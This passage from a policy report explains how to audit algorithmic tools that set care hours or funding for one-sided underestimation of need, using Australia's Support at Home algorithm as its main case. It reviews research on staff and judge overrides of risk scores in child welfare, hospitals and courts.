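For a model that sets hours or budgets, the auditor should draw a random sample of everyone the model has scored, including people the agency refused. A re-review of denials alone can't find people whose awards were too small or too large. Assessors from outside the agency then visit each person in the sample and estimate need by a written standard, without seeing the score, the earlier award or the budget. The auditor subtracts each new assessment from the model's estimate and averages the differences. Suppose the differences for 400 people average −3 hours, with a standard deviation of 8 hours. The 95% confidence interval is then about −3.8 to −2.2 hours, which would be strong evidence of underestimation if the assessors were right on average.

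Refused applicants are usually a small group, so an auditor may want to oversample them and adjust the average. Suppose an agency has 9,000 clients and 1,000 refused applicants, and assessors visit 200 of each. If the average error is −1 hour for clients and −6 for refused applicants, the overall figure is

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−6) = −1.5 hours

Leaving out the refused applicants would give −1, and counting the two groups equally would give −3.5.

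*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) illustrates why refused cases need checking, although it concerns job advertisements that AI had labeled as remote or not. About 95% of the advertisements labeled as remote were remote, but the first estimate of the relationship between remote work and pay was nearly 40% too low because of errors among the advertisements without the label. The paper recommends sampling both groups and hiding the pay from readers, who might otherwise tend to call a well-paid job remote. For one AI model's labels, reading 350 advertisements was enough to settle the question.

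The inspector general's 2022 review was less strict. The files contained the insurers' reasons for each denial, which could have influenced the reviewers. Also, a panel of three physicians discussed a case only if the first physician thought the care was necessary or wanted to consult colleagues; otherwise the denial stood. The panel could therefore correct a physician who wrongly thought care was necessary, but not one who was wrongly confident that it was unnecessary, so the 13.3% figure may be too low.

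Blind assessors can still share the agency's assumptions, as Ontario's coordinators may have done. It would be better to recruit assessors from a well-funded service, have two of them visit some of the same people, and publish how often they disagree. Even then, the sample covers only people in the agency's files, so finding those who never applied requires a population survey.

### The balance of overrides

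When staff can replace a model's output, their changes are also evidence. The auditor needs the original output, the replacement and the rules on who may make changes. Suppose staff review 1,000 cases, raise 120 awards by an average of 4 hours and lower 30 by an average of 2 hours. The net increase is 480 − 60 = 420 hours, or 0.42 hours per case.

An excess of increases suggests underestimation, but the rules for changing awards can easily create or hide such an excess. If raising an award requires a manager's signature and lowering it doesn't, staff will record fewer increases than they think clients need. Staff may have left the 850 cases unchanged because they agreed with the model, lacked time or feared discipline. Staff who have seen the model's number may also stay close to it, so 0.42 hours is a poor estimate of the error's size even when the direction is right.

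### An audit plan

An auditor first writes down the standard of need, the label and how the agency uses the scores. If staff use the scores only to rank people, the auditor can focus on differences between groups. If staff use them to set hours or budgets, the average error also matters.

Auditors can next use existing files to check whether awards bunch at limits, compare awards for similar people in different offices, and examine appeals, overrides and later harm. These tests are cheap and can show where to look further. None can show that a model is free of one-sided error, because each can miss a shortfall that affects everyone. A clear warning sign, such as a cluster of awards that moves when the budget limit changes, is reason enough to stop treating the scores as estimates of need while the audit continues.

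The decisive test is blind reassessment of a random sample. Before it begins, the agency should decide how large an average error it would accept. Bellibatlu and colleagues use a three-way rule for most of their tests: a model passes only if the whole confidence interval is within the acceptable range, and fails only if the whole interval is outside it. They exclude their own test of need from the decision to deploy a model, because its result depends on the chosen measure. That caution is understandable for a count of illnesses, but a well-run reassessment in hours should count. With a margin of one hour either way, the rule would work like this:

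| 95% confidence interval for the average signed error | Result |
|---|---|
| −0.6 to 0.4 hours | Clears the model on average error |
| −3.8 to −2.2 hours | Model underestimates need |
| 1.3 to 2.9 hours | Model overestimates need |
| −1.6 to 0.2 hours | Inconclusive; reassess more people |

Before the auditor clears a model that sets amounts, the result should also hold within each band of scores, especially the highest, and for each major group and district. Otherwise, awards that are too high for some people could hide awards that are too low for others. For a model that only ranks people, average need at the same score should differ between groups by no more than the agreed margin. In both cases, the auditor should also check whether people whose awards matched the new assessments still came to avoidable harm, which would suggest that the assessors' standard is too low.

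This test needs a large sample. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 8 hours, reassessing 250 people gives a margin of error of about one hour, so the model would pass only if its measured error was almost exactly zero. Reassessing 1,000 people reduces the margin to about half an hour. A small agency may not be able to afford that for every group, in which case the accurate result to report would be "inconclusive" rather than "no evidence of bias".

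## Australia's aged-care tool, which assessors cannot overrule

Since November 1, 2025, an algorithm has set the funding level of each newly assessed person under Support at Home, Australia's national program that helps older people stay in their own homes. Assessors can't replace a level they think is wrong, which largely rules out one of the easiest tests for one-sided error, counting how often staff raise or lower a model's output. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, found in October 2026 that the government was running the system unreasonably, but the Ombudsman did not test whether the system's results were clinically correct.

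### From an assessor's entries to a funding level

An assessor visits or phones the older person and fills in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The form includes 11 established clinical tests and questionnaires, which assessors use as needed. Officials told a Senate hearing that an assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, and that about 24% of assessments are done by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

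The assessor then runs the algorithm, which can find the person ineligible, recommend an entry-level program of basic help, or assign one of eight Support at Home levels. Level 1 is worth about A$10,731 a year and level 8 about A$78,100, according to HealthTimes. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority for a place.

Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the funding calculation. The first covers what the person can and can't do, and the second covers how well their needs are already being met. The third adds "compounding factors", which make the person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

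Because of the second layer, the result can depend on the help a person already gets as well as on their disability. If Ruth's daughter washes and dresses her every morning and the tool counts those needs as met, Ruth may get a lower level than an equally disabled person with no family nearby. That is reasonable if her daughter is willing to continue, but not if she is helping only because Ruth lacks paid care.

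Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. An official told the hearing that the notes help the assessor write a support plan, which happens after the algorithm has set the funding. For example, an assessor might write that a client has stopped drinking in the evening for fear of falling on the way to the toilet. That note can influence which services the plan recommends, but the problem can only affect the funding level if one of the form's scored answers captures it.

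### Where the thresholds came from

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* fairly describes the way the algorithm runs as rules-based. However, people chose the numbers in the rules, and the third layer consists of regression equations, which analysts normally fit to data. A rules-based tool can therefore reproduce a past shortfall as easily as a machine-learning model can.

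Whether this one did depends on what the analysts fitted the equations to and how they drew the lines between the eight levels. The department's released papers and the early design work do not settle either question. The Aged Care Rules, the regulations behind the program, set out the first two layers but not the equations. The department told assessment organizations that it had built the algorithm "on data from over 22,000 assessments", which identifies the data but not the label. There are at least three possibilities:

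| Possible basis for the levels | Evidence for it | What the tool would inherit |
|---|---|---|
| Past care packages | More than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed changes to the algorithm | Any shortfall or excess in the old awards |
| Judgments by experts or assessors | The 2023 trial recorded recommended services | The judges' standard, including any habit of allowing for the budget |
| A budget total | The department also used the trial data for budget costings | A ceiling on the total, whatever people need |

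None of this evidence is strong. The 2024–25 assessments were made while people were still receiving packages under the old four-level program, but the analysts may have used only the answers on the forms, not the packages that followed. Budget costings are also weak evidence, since any government would want to know how many people would fall into each level before paying. The evidence for expert judgment is slightly stronger. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* describes experts scoring the support a person would need from the answers on an assessment, though it doesn't explain how their scores became dollar amounts.

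An early design paper, HealthConsult's *Options for the assessment, classification and funding model* (2020), considered grouping people by "similar needs/expected resource use", although needs and expected resource use differ in a rationed service. HealthConsult also considered adapting a home-care version of Resource Utilization Groups, the classification that led to the lawsuits in Arkansas, but preferred a new system designed for Australia, to be developed and tested in a later phase.

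The department published information about the algorithm on October 6, 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results. Reproducing the results would show only that the software follows its rules. Inherited underestimation is suspected in Australia's tool but has not been established. To find out whether the rules carry an old budget forward, experts would also need to know the label and the reasons for each threshold.

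### How assessors lost the override

Under the old program, clinical assessors used a chart of needs and care levels to help them decide. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Guidance Framework for Home Care Package Level User Guide* (2024) presents the chart as an aid to assessors' clinical expertise.

Work on the new tool began in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors practiced on actors playing older people. An official told the Senate hearing that assessors could override the tool's result at that stage. A national trial followed in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months.

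The department then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the trial data was good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before it directly affected funding. Its review did not cover whether the tool would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker, and it urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion.

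Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for using them. Assessors rarely used the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. Any equations that relied on these measures would have been based on few cases, which makes the estimates for people with these problems less certain but doesn't make them too low.

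Officials told the hearing that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget. On October 31, 2025, the day before the launch, the department planned calls to all the assessment organizations to explain the new limits. Assessors would have to accept the tool's result for ongoing home support, with no exception for First Nations people. The department cited legal advice that the Rules don't allow any other level.

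Assessors can still use the software's override function to recommend residential care and a few short-term services. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) has instructions for overriding the tool in favor of restorative care, which helps people regain abilities, or end-of-life care. The software prompts assessors for a reason when they override a result. So the government could probably restore the wider power without much new technology, though it would need to change the law.

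### The government's case

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the hearing that the old system wasn't working. People with similar clinical needs received very different amounts of support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of packages at the top level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Pugh also said some people had received more money than they needed, and pointed to the A$4 billion in unspent funds that had built up under the old program.

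The regional gap is the stronger evidence. Differences in health could explain some of it, but probably not a top-level share more than twice the national one. At least some areas were probably not matching awards to need, though the figures don't show which.

The unspent A$4 billion could, like Idaho's unspent budgets, reflect a shortage of providers or charges that people couldn't afford, rather than generous awards. In a 2026 Retirement Village Residents Association survey with 2,451 responses, residents said providers were hard to find and some services were unavailable. The survey covers the new program, but similar shortages under the old one would also have left money unspent.

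If people's previous packages were too high on average, a tool that gives them less could be correcting an overestimate. Its critics therefore need better evidence than a comparison with those packages.

### Evidence that the levels are too low

Much of the criticism relies on that comparison. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that the tool has assessed people as needing less support than they were already receiving, or than they clearly need. By April 2026, assessors, families and advocacy groups had raised hundreds of complaints and concerns, according to MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026). MND Australia represents people with motor neurone disease, who can lose abilities very quickly. These complaints are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show the tool's average error,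 because people rarely complain about getting too much. Some critics say the tool also places other people far too high.

The Open Forum article argues that the tool's funding "may be systematically lower" than experts would set, and that the tool could underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs, though it also points out that no studies have measured how well such assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. It adds that each of the 11 clinical tools has its own error rate and that the errors compound. Compounding errors may well make individual results less reliable, but they would lower the average result only if most of the tools erred on the low side.

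The most senior critic is the Inspector-General of Aged Care, who independently oversees the system. Her submission to a Senate inquiry, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), describes flaws in the tool, along with long waits and charges that fall most heavily on people who need the most care. In her view, many of the program's features also ration access and limit government spending, whatever their stated purpose. She argues that this is a false economy. Residential care costs taxpayers about A$123,000 per person a year, compared with about A$30,000 for support at home. The possible savings are smaller than that gap if people in residential care need more help than people at home, but delaying even some admissions could save a lot of money.

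Her submission is better evidence of rationing than of a faulty estimate. For example, people can start on a "minimum service offer", which pays only part of the funding for their level, and she asks whether 60% is an appropriate share. The partial funding is an explicit decision about supply, made after the tool has estimated need, but it would distort any later model trained on these people's spending.

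The Inspector-General recommended that, by December 31, 2026, clinical assessors be able to override inappropriate results. She also asked the government to confirm that its planned evaluation will examine whether people get the right funding for their full care needs. The second recommendation would do more to show whether the tool tends to underestimate or overestimate need.

### What the review figures can show

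People have 28 days to ask the department to review a decision about their level. At the Senate hearing, Pugh said the department had registered about 800 requests for review since November 1, 2025. It had finished 181 and changed the decision in 24, or 13%. About 619 were still waiting, so the final share could be much higher or lower. The share also may not apply to people who didn't ask for a review, because nobody had reviewed their cases.

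The count covers all decisions by assessment organizations under the new law, so some of the 800 requests may not concern funding levels. It also doesn't show how many of the 24 changes raised someone's level, or by how much.

A bigger problem is the standard reviewers apply. The law requires decisions about levels to follow the Rules, so it seems a reviewer can correct a wrong answer on the form but cannot decide that the right answers led to too little funding. If so, many of the 157 unchanged decisions could be correct applications of a formula that underestimates need. The reviews would then only check data entry, and even a success rate of zero would be weak evidence that people were getting enough care.

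The reviews also do not cover most people who transferred from the old program, because the department did not reassess them at the time. They may not learn their level under the new tool until their health gets worse and they ask for more help.

### The Ombudsman, the Senate and the reviews to come

On October 26, 2026, the Ombudsman published its findings on how the department runs and explains the system. It found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries produce a result, and it called the tool a "technological black box" unless the department made it more transparent. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The two statements are compatible, because experts can easily read regression equations, but only if they are given them.

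The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the Robodebt Royal Commission, which investigated a government scheme that used automated calculations to pursue welfare recipients for debts many did not owe. One was to give people plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

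The department defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and the 200,000 later assessments. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier laws. This objection is fair because assessors could override the tool in the early trial, so its results don't establish that the tool is safe without an override. But the Ombudsman did not estimate how often people get the wrong level, so the report can't show whether the levels are too low or too high on average.

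The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let assessment delegates, the officials who make the final decision, replace the tool's result with their own if it is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027.

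In November 2026, a Senate committee's interim report also called for immediate changes to the law so that human assessors could override the algorithm. The committee found that flawed automated scoring causes severe delays in care, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Delay is a separate harm from a care level that is too low, because someone at the right level can still wait months for a place, and faster service would not correct a wrong level. The Senate has already passed a bill to restore human decisions, but the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, according to the petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. The petition supports the bill, so this is one side's account of the dispute.

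The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, due to report in the first half of 2027. The review is the best opportunity so far to measure the error, if it includes a blind reassessment of a random sample. If the reviewers examine only the rules and complaints, they will probably be no better able than the Ombudsman to tell whether the levels are right.

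### What an auditor loses without an override

When assessors can't record a different level, the files make disagreement look like agreement. Suppose four clients have these levels:

| Client | Tool's level | Level the assessor would choose | Level on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Ruth | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Carl | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Dan | 6 | 5 | 6 |

An auditor who could see the third column would find that the tool rated clients half a level lower on average than the assessors did, and that the two disagreed about three of the four clients. This wouldn't prove the assessors right, but it would show the auditor which cases to examine. Without the column, the tool and the assessors seem to agree every time. At the Senate hearing, officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

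The department told assessment organizations that it would monitor overrides and use its contracts with them to manage any that went against the guidance, though it promised to be supportive at first. A low count of the remaining overrides would therefore be weak evidence that assessors agreed with the tool, because they might only be following instructions. The alleged naviHealth target would create the same problem.

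From June 29, 2026, delegates could send an assessment back to the assessor for correction and see both the original result and the new one. This is useful for fixing mistakes and may be creating a partial record of disagreement. But Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change "a potential workaround" that spares the department from admitting there is a problem.

If changing an answer is the only way to change the level, assessors may be tempted to change correct answers. An assessor who thinks Ann needs level 5 might change her difficulty with bathing from moderate to severe. Ann would get more care, but an auditor could not tell the change from a real correction. Such changes could also distort the equations if they are later refitted to the care people turn out to need. If many people marked "severe" had only moderate difficulty, the new equations would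 underestimate the needs of people whose difficulty really was severe.

In Australia, people with the same scored answers get the same level, so there are fewer differences in hours between similar people. Sinn's Ontario test relied on such differences, so it would also be harder to repeat in Australia.

Strict thresholds also make it possible to test whether a funding level is too low. People who score just below the line for level 5 are nearly identical to those just above it, but get less money. If they later had more falls or hospital stays than people just above the line, the lower level was probably too little for some of them. This comparison works best when nobody can override the result, because overrides would move the neediest people across the line. Researchers would need the underlying scores from the department, and the comparison would fail if assessors had edited answers to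 get people over the line.

The department could also recover most of the lost information while keeping its awards consistent. Assessors could record the level they would choose before they run the algorithm, with no effect on the person's funding. This would add a few minutes to an assessment that can take three hours, and the department could then publish the average gap between the assessors' choices and the algorithm's for each region and level.

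## What staff overrides show

Assessors in Australia can't override the aged-care tool, but staff in many other services can override the tools they use. A triage nurse's override may be closer to what a patient needs than the model's estimate, because the nurse can see the patient. It may also be a mistake, or a precaution the nurse would take with anyone. Overrides are good evidence of underestimation only if staff have information the model lacks and don't tend to overestimate or underestimate need themselves. The main studies come from child protection, emergency medicine and the courts, so they are only indirect evidence about home-care hours.

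### Workers who noticed wrong scores

A fault in a child-welfare risk model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an accidental experiment. Staff at the county's hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score reached 18, the software labeled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it. The county later discovered that the fault had turned some of the model's inputs into zeros. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

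De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with corrected ones in 11,802 referrals. Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases whose corrected score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Their judgment seems to have been sound, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Workers also followed the mandatory label less often when it was wrong (57% of cases) than overall (66%).

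They were worse at catching scores that were too high. Outside the top band of scores, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. If a care agency's staff behaved the same way, and its model made as many errors upward as downward, the override log would contain more increases than decreases even though the model was right on average. Other professions may lean the other way. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who tended to discount mistakenly high sentencing recommendations but to accept mistakenly low ones for violent offenses.

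The hotline workers had advantages that care staff may lack. They heard the call, had done the job before the score existed, and could find the correct family history in the county's records. When a model underestimates need because its label reflects an old budget, staff have no correct figure to look up, and many of them learned the job under the same budget.

The workers' overrides also could not have shown that scores were too low overall. Workers investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the agency introduced the score, which De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the agency investigating as many cases as it had capacity for. Workers could choose one family over another, but if they thought every score was too low, they had little room to investigate more families.

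### Gaps between groups

Later work in Allegheny County found that workers narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of rerunning an earlier analysis on better data from the county. Following the score alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of White children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers who had the score investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The gap shrank partly because workers investigated fewer children overall, but the ratio of the Black rate to the White rate also fell, from 1.36 to 1.16.

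A smaller gap doesn't necessarily match the danger the children faced more closely, and the accuracy figures don't show whether it does. In the first analysis, the score alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and workers were right for 46.5%. With the new data, the score would have been right for 48.4% and workers were right for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which was more accurate. They also point out that decisions affect the outcomes used to judge them. The county removes a child from home only after an investigation, so a decision to investigate can help produce the removal that makes it look correct.

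### A randomized trial in Colorado

Hospital records avoid much of that problem. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose families had a score available later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell, though the drop was barely statistically significant. The teams investigated about 30% of cases whether or not they could see a score.

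Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children when they had the tool. The chance of an investigation barely rose with the score in either group. Children were still better off when the teams had the tool, although an auditor who counted every uninvestigated high score as an override would have concluded that the teams ignored it. The score summarized a family's history but not the new allegation, which only the team had. The teams' notes suggest that the score helped them weigh the allegation against that history.

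Staff may also have departed from some scores for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Among children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little. Similarly, a care assessor might refuse extra hours to someone who needs help but wouldn't benefit from the kind on offer. The log would record a decrease, which an auditor could mistake for a sign that the model had overestimated need.

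Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favored the algorithm, this would probably have done no better than the teams did. That is encouraging, but team members had time to talk and could argue with each other. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that triage nurses have 3 to 5 minutes for each patient.

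### A test for information the model lacks

Comparing the accuracy of staff and model doesn't show whether staff know something extra, because people can have useful information and still make worse decisions overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that separates the two. Let X be the recorded facts about a patient, D the doctor's decision and Y what later happened. The test starts from the assumption that the doctor adds nothing:

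among patients with the same X, D is unrelated to Y

It then checks whether the data contradict that assumption.

1. Pair up patients whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the doctors' errors, meaning patients they admitted who didn't need it and patients they sent home who did.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two patients' decisions. Then count the errors again.
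4. Repeat the third step many times.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions did at least as well as the real ones.

If doctors had only the recorded facts, they would choose between two patients with identical records by chance, and swapping the two decisions would remove errors as often as it added them. So if shuffled decisions almost never do as well as the actual ones, the doctors were using information that isn't in the file.

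Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as an error if the patient died or had to return to the hospital within that time. The table compares the doctors with two simple rules.

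| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The first rule caught almost as many patients in danger as the doctors did, and it admitted fewer people. Given these figures, a hospital might be tempted to let the score decide whom to admit.

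But the doctors passed the test easily. The researchers formed 1,808 pairs, 265 of which were not exact matches. In most pairs, swapping the decisions made no difference because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In the other 70, swapping added errors in 66 and removed them in 4, which is about as surprising as getting 66 heads in 70 coin tosses. A doctor might learn by asking, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't among the nine facts.

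The main weakness is that the test assumes decisions don't affect outcomes. A patient may be more likely to have a procedure simply because they are in a hospital bed. Two facts reduce this problem but don't remove it. At these hospitals, a specialist usually decided whether to do the procedure, not the emergency doctor who admitted the patient, and the researchers counted return visits by patients sent home.

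The test also can't detect one-sided error. Suppose two home-care clients have identical forms but need 16 and 24 hours a week, and an assessor awards them 11 and 19. Using squared errors as the measure of loss:

actual awards: (−5)² + (−5)² = 50

swapped awards: (+3)² + (−13)² = 178

Swapping the two awards makes the result much worse, so the assessor clearly knows which client needs more. But both awards are 5 hours too low. An assessor can therefore improve the model's ranking of clients and still underestimate need in general, as the model does.

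For a care agency, the choice of outcome matters even more than it did for the hospitals. If Y is the number of hours the agency later paid for, assessors could pass the test by knowing which requests a manager tends to approve, which is expertise about the budget rather than about need. To test for expertise about need, the agency has to use a reference measure as Y, such as an independent reassessment.

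### Overrides that make decisions worse

The strongest evidence against trusting overrides comes from bail judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large US city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and judges could override it. By law, the judges' only aim was to limit missed court dates and new arrests while releasing most people.

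A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so they could get around the selective labels problem by measuring how misconduct changed from stricter judges to more lenient ones. They then extended that trend to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given risk score.

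On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. In a survey, the other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

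An override log that mixes the two kinds of judge would mostly contain noise. But these judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, whereas Allegheny's workers heard the call and the emergency doctors examined the patient. That may explain much of the difference in results. An aged-care assessor who spends three hours with a client may be more like the doctors, but no one has tested this.

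Override rates can also mislead about whether staff are more lenient or harsher than the algorithm. The judges rejected 54% of recommendations to detain and only 12% of recommendations to release, but they made roughly 9 lenient overrides and 10 harsh ones per 100 cases, because the algorithm recommended release in about 84% of cases.

Staff can also override too rarely. Automation bias is the tendency to follow software despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research that links this bias to complex tasks and time pressure. People with the bias miss problems that the software didn't flag, or act on recommendations they should have questioned. Too many warnings could have the opposite effect. If hospital software flagged nearly every prescription, doctors might dismiss its warnings out of habit, and a high override rate would show little about whether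 any one warning was right.

### What distorts an override log

Even well-informed staff may leave a poor record of what they know. Suppose a model gives Ruth 12 hours of home care a week when she needs 20. What the assessor logs depends on the assessor's circumstances.

| What happens | Hours in the log | Apparent shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor judges her need correctly and records it | 20 | 8 |
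| The assessor is used to tight budgets and thinks 16 is enough | 16 | 4 |
| The same assessor sees the 12 first and moves only halfway | 14 | 2 |
| The assessor has no time to fill in the override form | 12 | 0 |
| The assessor has a target for accepting the model's figure | 12 | 0 |
| The assessor expects a manager to halve any increase | 28 | 16 |
| Ruth never asks for an assessment | No entry | Unknown |

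Most of these distortions make the shortfall look smaller than it is, but asking for 28 hours makes it look twice as large. Something similar may already happen on hospital wards, where Meredith and colleagues suspected that nurses were placing patients in too high a level. Targets can also keep staff from voicing disagreement, as naviHealth's alleged 1% target could have done.

The supply of places can affect the log too. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) examined homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. Departures from the usual pattern of placements shifted toward a service when people had recently left it, and fell when it was congested. They were also more common on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain this timing. The caseworkers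 were not shown recommendations, so the researchers inferred the usual pattern from past decisions. Still, a log that changes with the number of free places partly reflects supply. In a service that is always full, staff may stop recording disagreements they can't act on.

### Accepted scores and upward overrides

In four rows of Ruth's table, the assessor believes or could see that she needs more than the log shows, and in two of those the log records plain acceptance. Real decision-makers also accept recommendations for reasons other than agreement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. Misconduct hardly changed. The judges probably wanted to avoid blame, since it's unlikely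 that they came to trust the algorithm more for such a short time.

A recommendation can also make a decision safer for the person making it. Albright, a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, which fits the idea that the recommendations reduced judges' liability for mistakes. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed decisions even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. An assessor in a care agency may likewise accept a recommendation of 12 hours because they won't have to defend it.

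Upward overrides are better evidence, because someone had to make the effort to disagree. But *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) gives reason not to take them at face value. The study followed 259,571 people on probation or supervised release in the US federal system. Officers overrode the risk tool for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of the changes were upward. An auditor who looked only at the direction of the overrides would have concluded that the tool badly underestimated risk.

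The officers' overrides seem to have made predictions of rearrest less accurate. Officers moved 17,001 people into the highest category, and 16.9% of them were rearrested within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone under supervision. Among people with overrides, the chance that the tool would rank someone who was rearrested above someone who wasn't fell from 67% to 56%. The officers weren't necessarily wrong about every case, because closer supervision may have prevented some arrests, much as intensive care protected the asthma patients. Officers may also have worried more about how serious a new crime would be than about how likely it was.

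The reasons for overrides help show which ones deserve attention. About half of the federal overrides followed policies for certain groups, mostly people convicted of sex offenses. After those overrides, the risk categories predicted rearrest barely better than chance. Discretionary overrides reduced predictive accuracy less, from 67% to 63%. A care agency's log could similarly contain many increases that a rule requires for everyone with a certain diagnosis, whatever the assessor thinks.

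The number of overrides doesn't reveal the size of the error either. Pokharel and colleagues show why with a model of a caseworker who can make only a few overrides. Each one gives a place to a household that would benefit more from it than the neediest household would. With two decisions left and one override, the caseworker should use it now only if

gain from overriding now ≥ average gain from keeping it for the last decision

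Suppose half of all decisions offer no gain and the rest offer 4 units on average. Keeping the override is worth 2 units, so the caseworker uses it now for any gain of 2 or more. If every gain doubled, keeping it would be worth 4, and the same decisions would qualify. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of decisions and overrides, as long as only the scale of the gains changes. If a care agency rationed increases in the same way, its log could look the same whether its model's estimates were 4 hours too low or 8. Pokharel and colleagues' model also illustrates that an override can be a deliberate choice to put benefit ahead of need.

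Most of the uncertainty, though, lies in the cases that staff left alone. Suppose an agency's staff review 1,000 awards, raise 150 by an average of 3 hours and accept the other 850. Assume that every increase brings the award exactly to what the person needs. If a blind reassessment found that the accepted awards were 2 hours too low on average, the model's average signed error would be

(150 × −3 + 850 × −2) / 1,000 = −2.15 hours

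If it found instead that they were 1 hour too high, the average would be

(150 × −3 + 850 × 1) / 1,000 = +0.4 hours

The log is identical in both cases. The 150 increases are a good reason to suspect that the model underestimates some people's needs, and the explanations staff recorded for them may suggest whose. To find out how large the error is, or even whether the model's estimates are too low or too high on average, the agency would have to reassess some of the 850 people whose awards nobody changed.

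## Training a model on overrides

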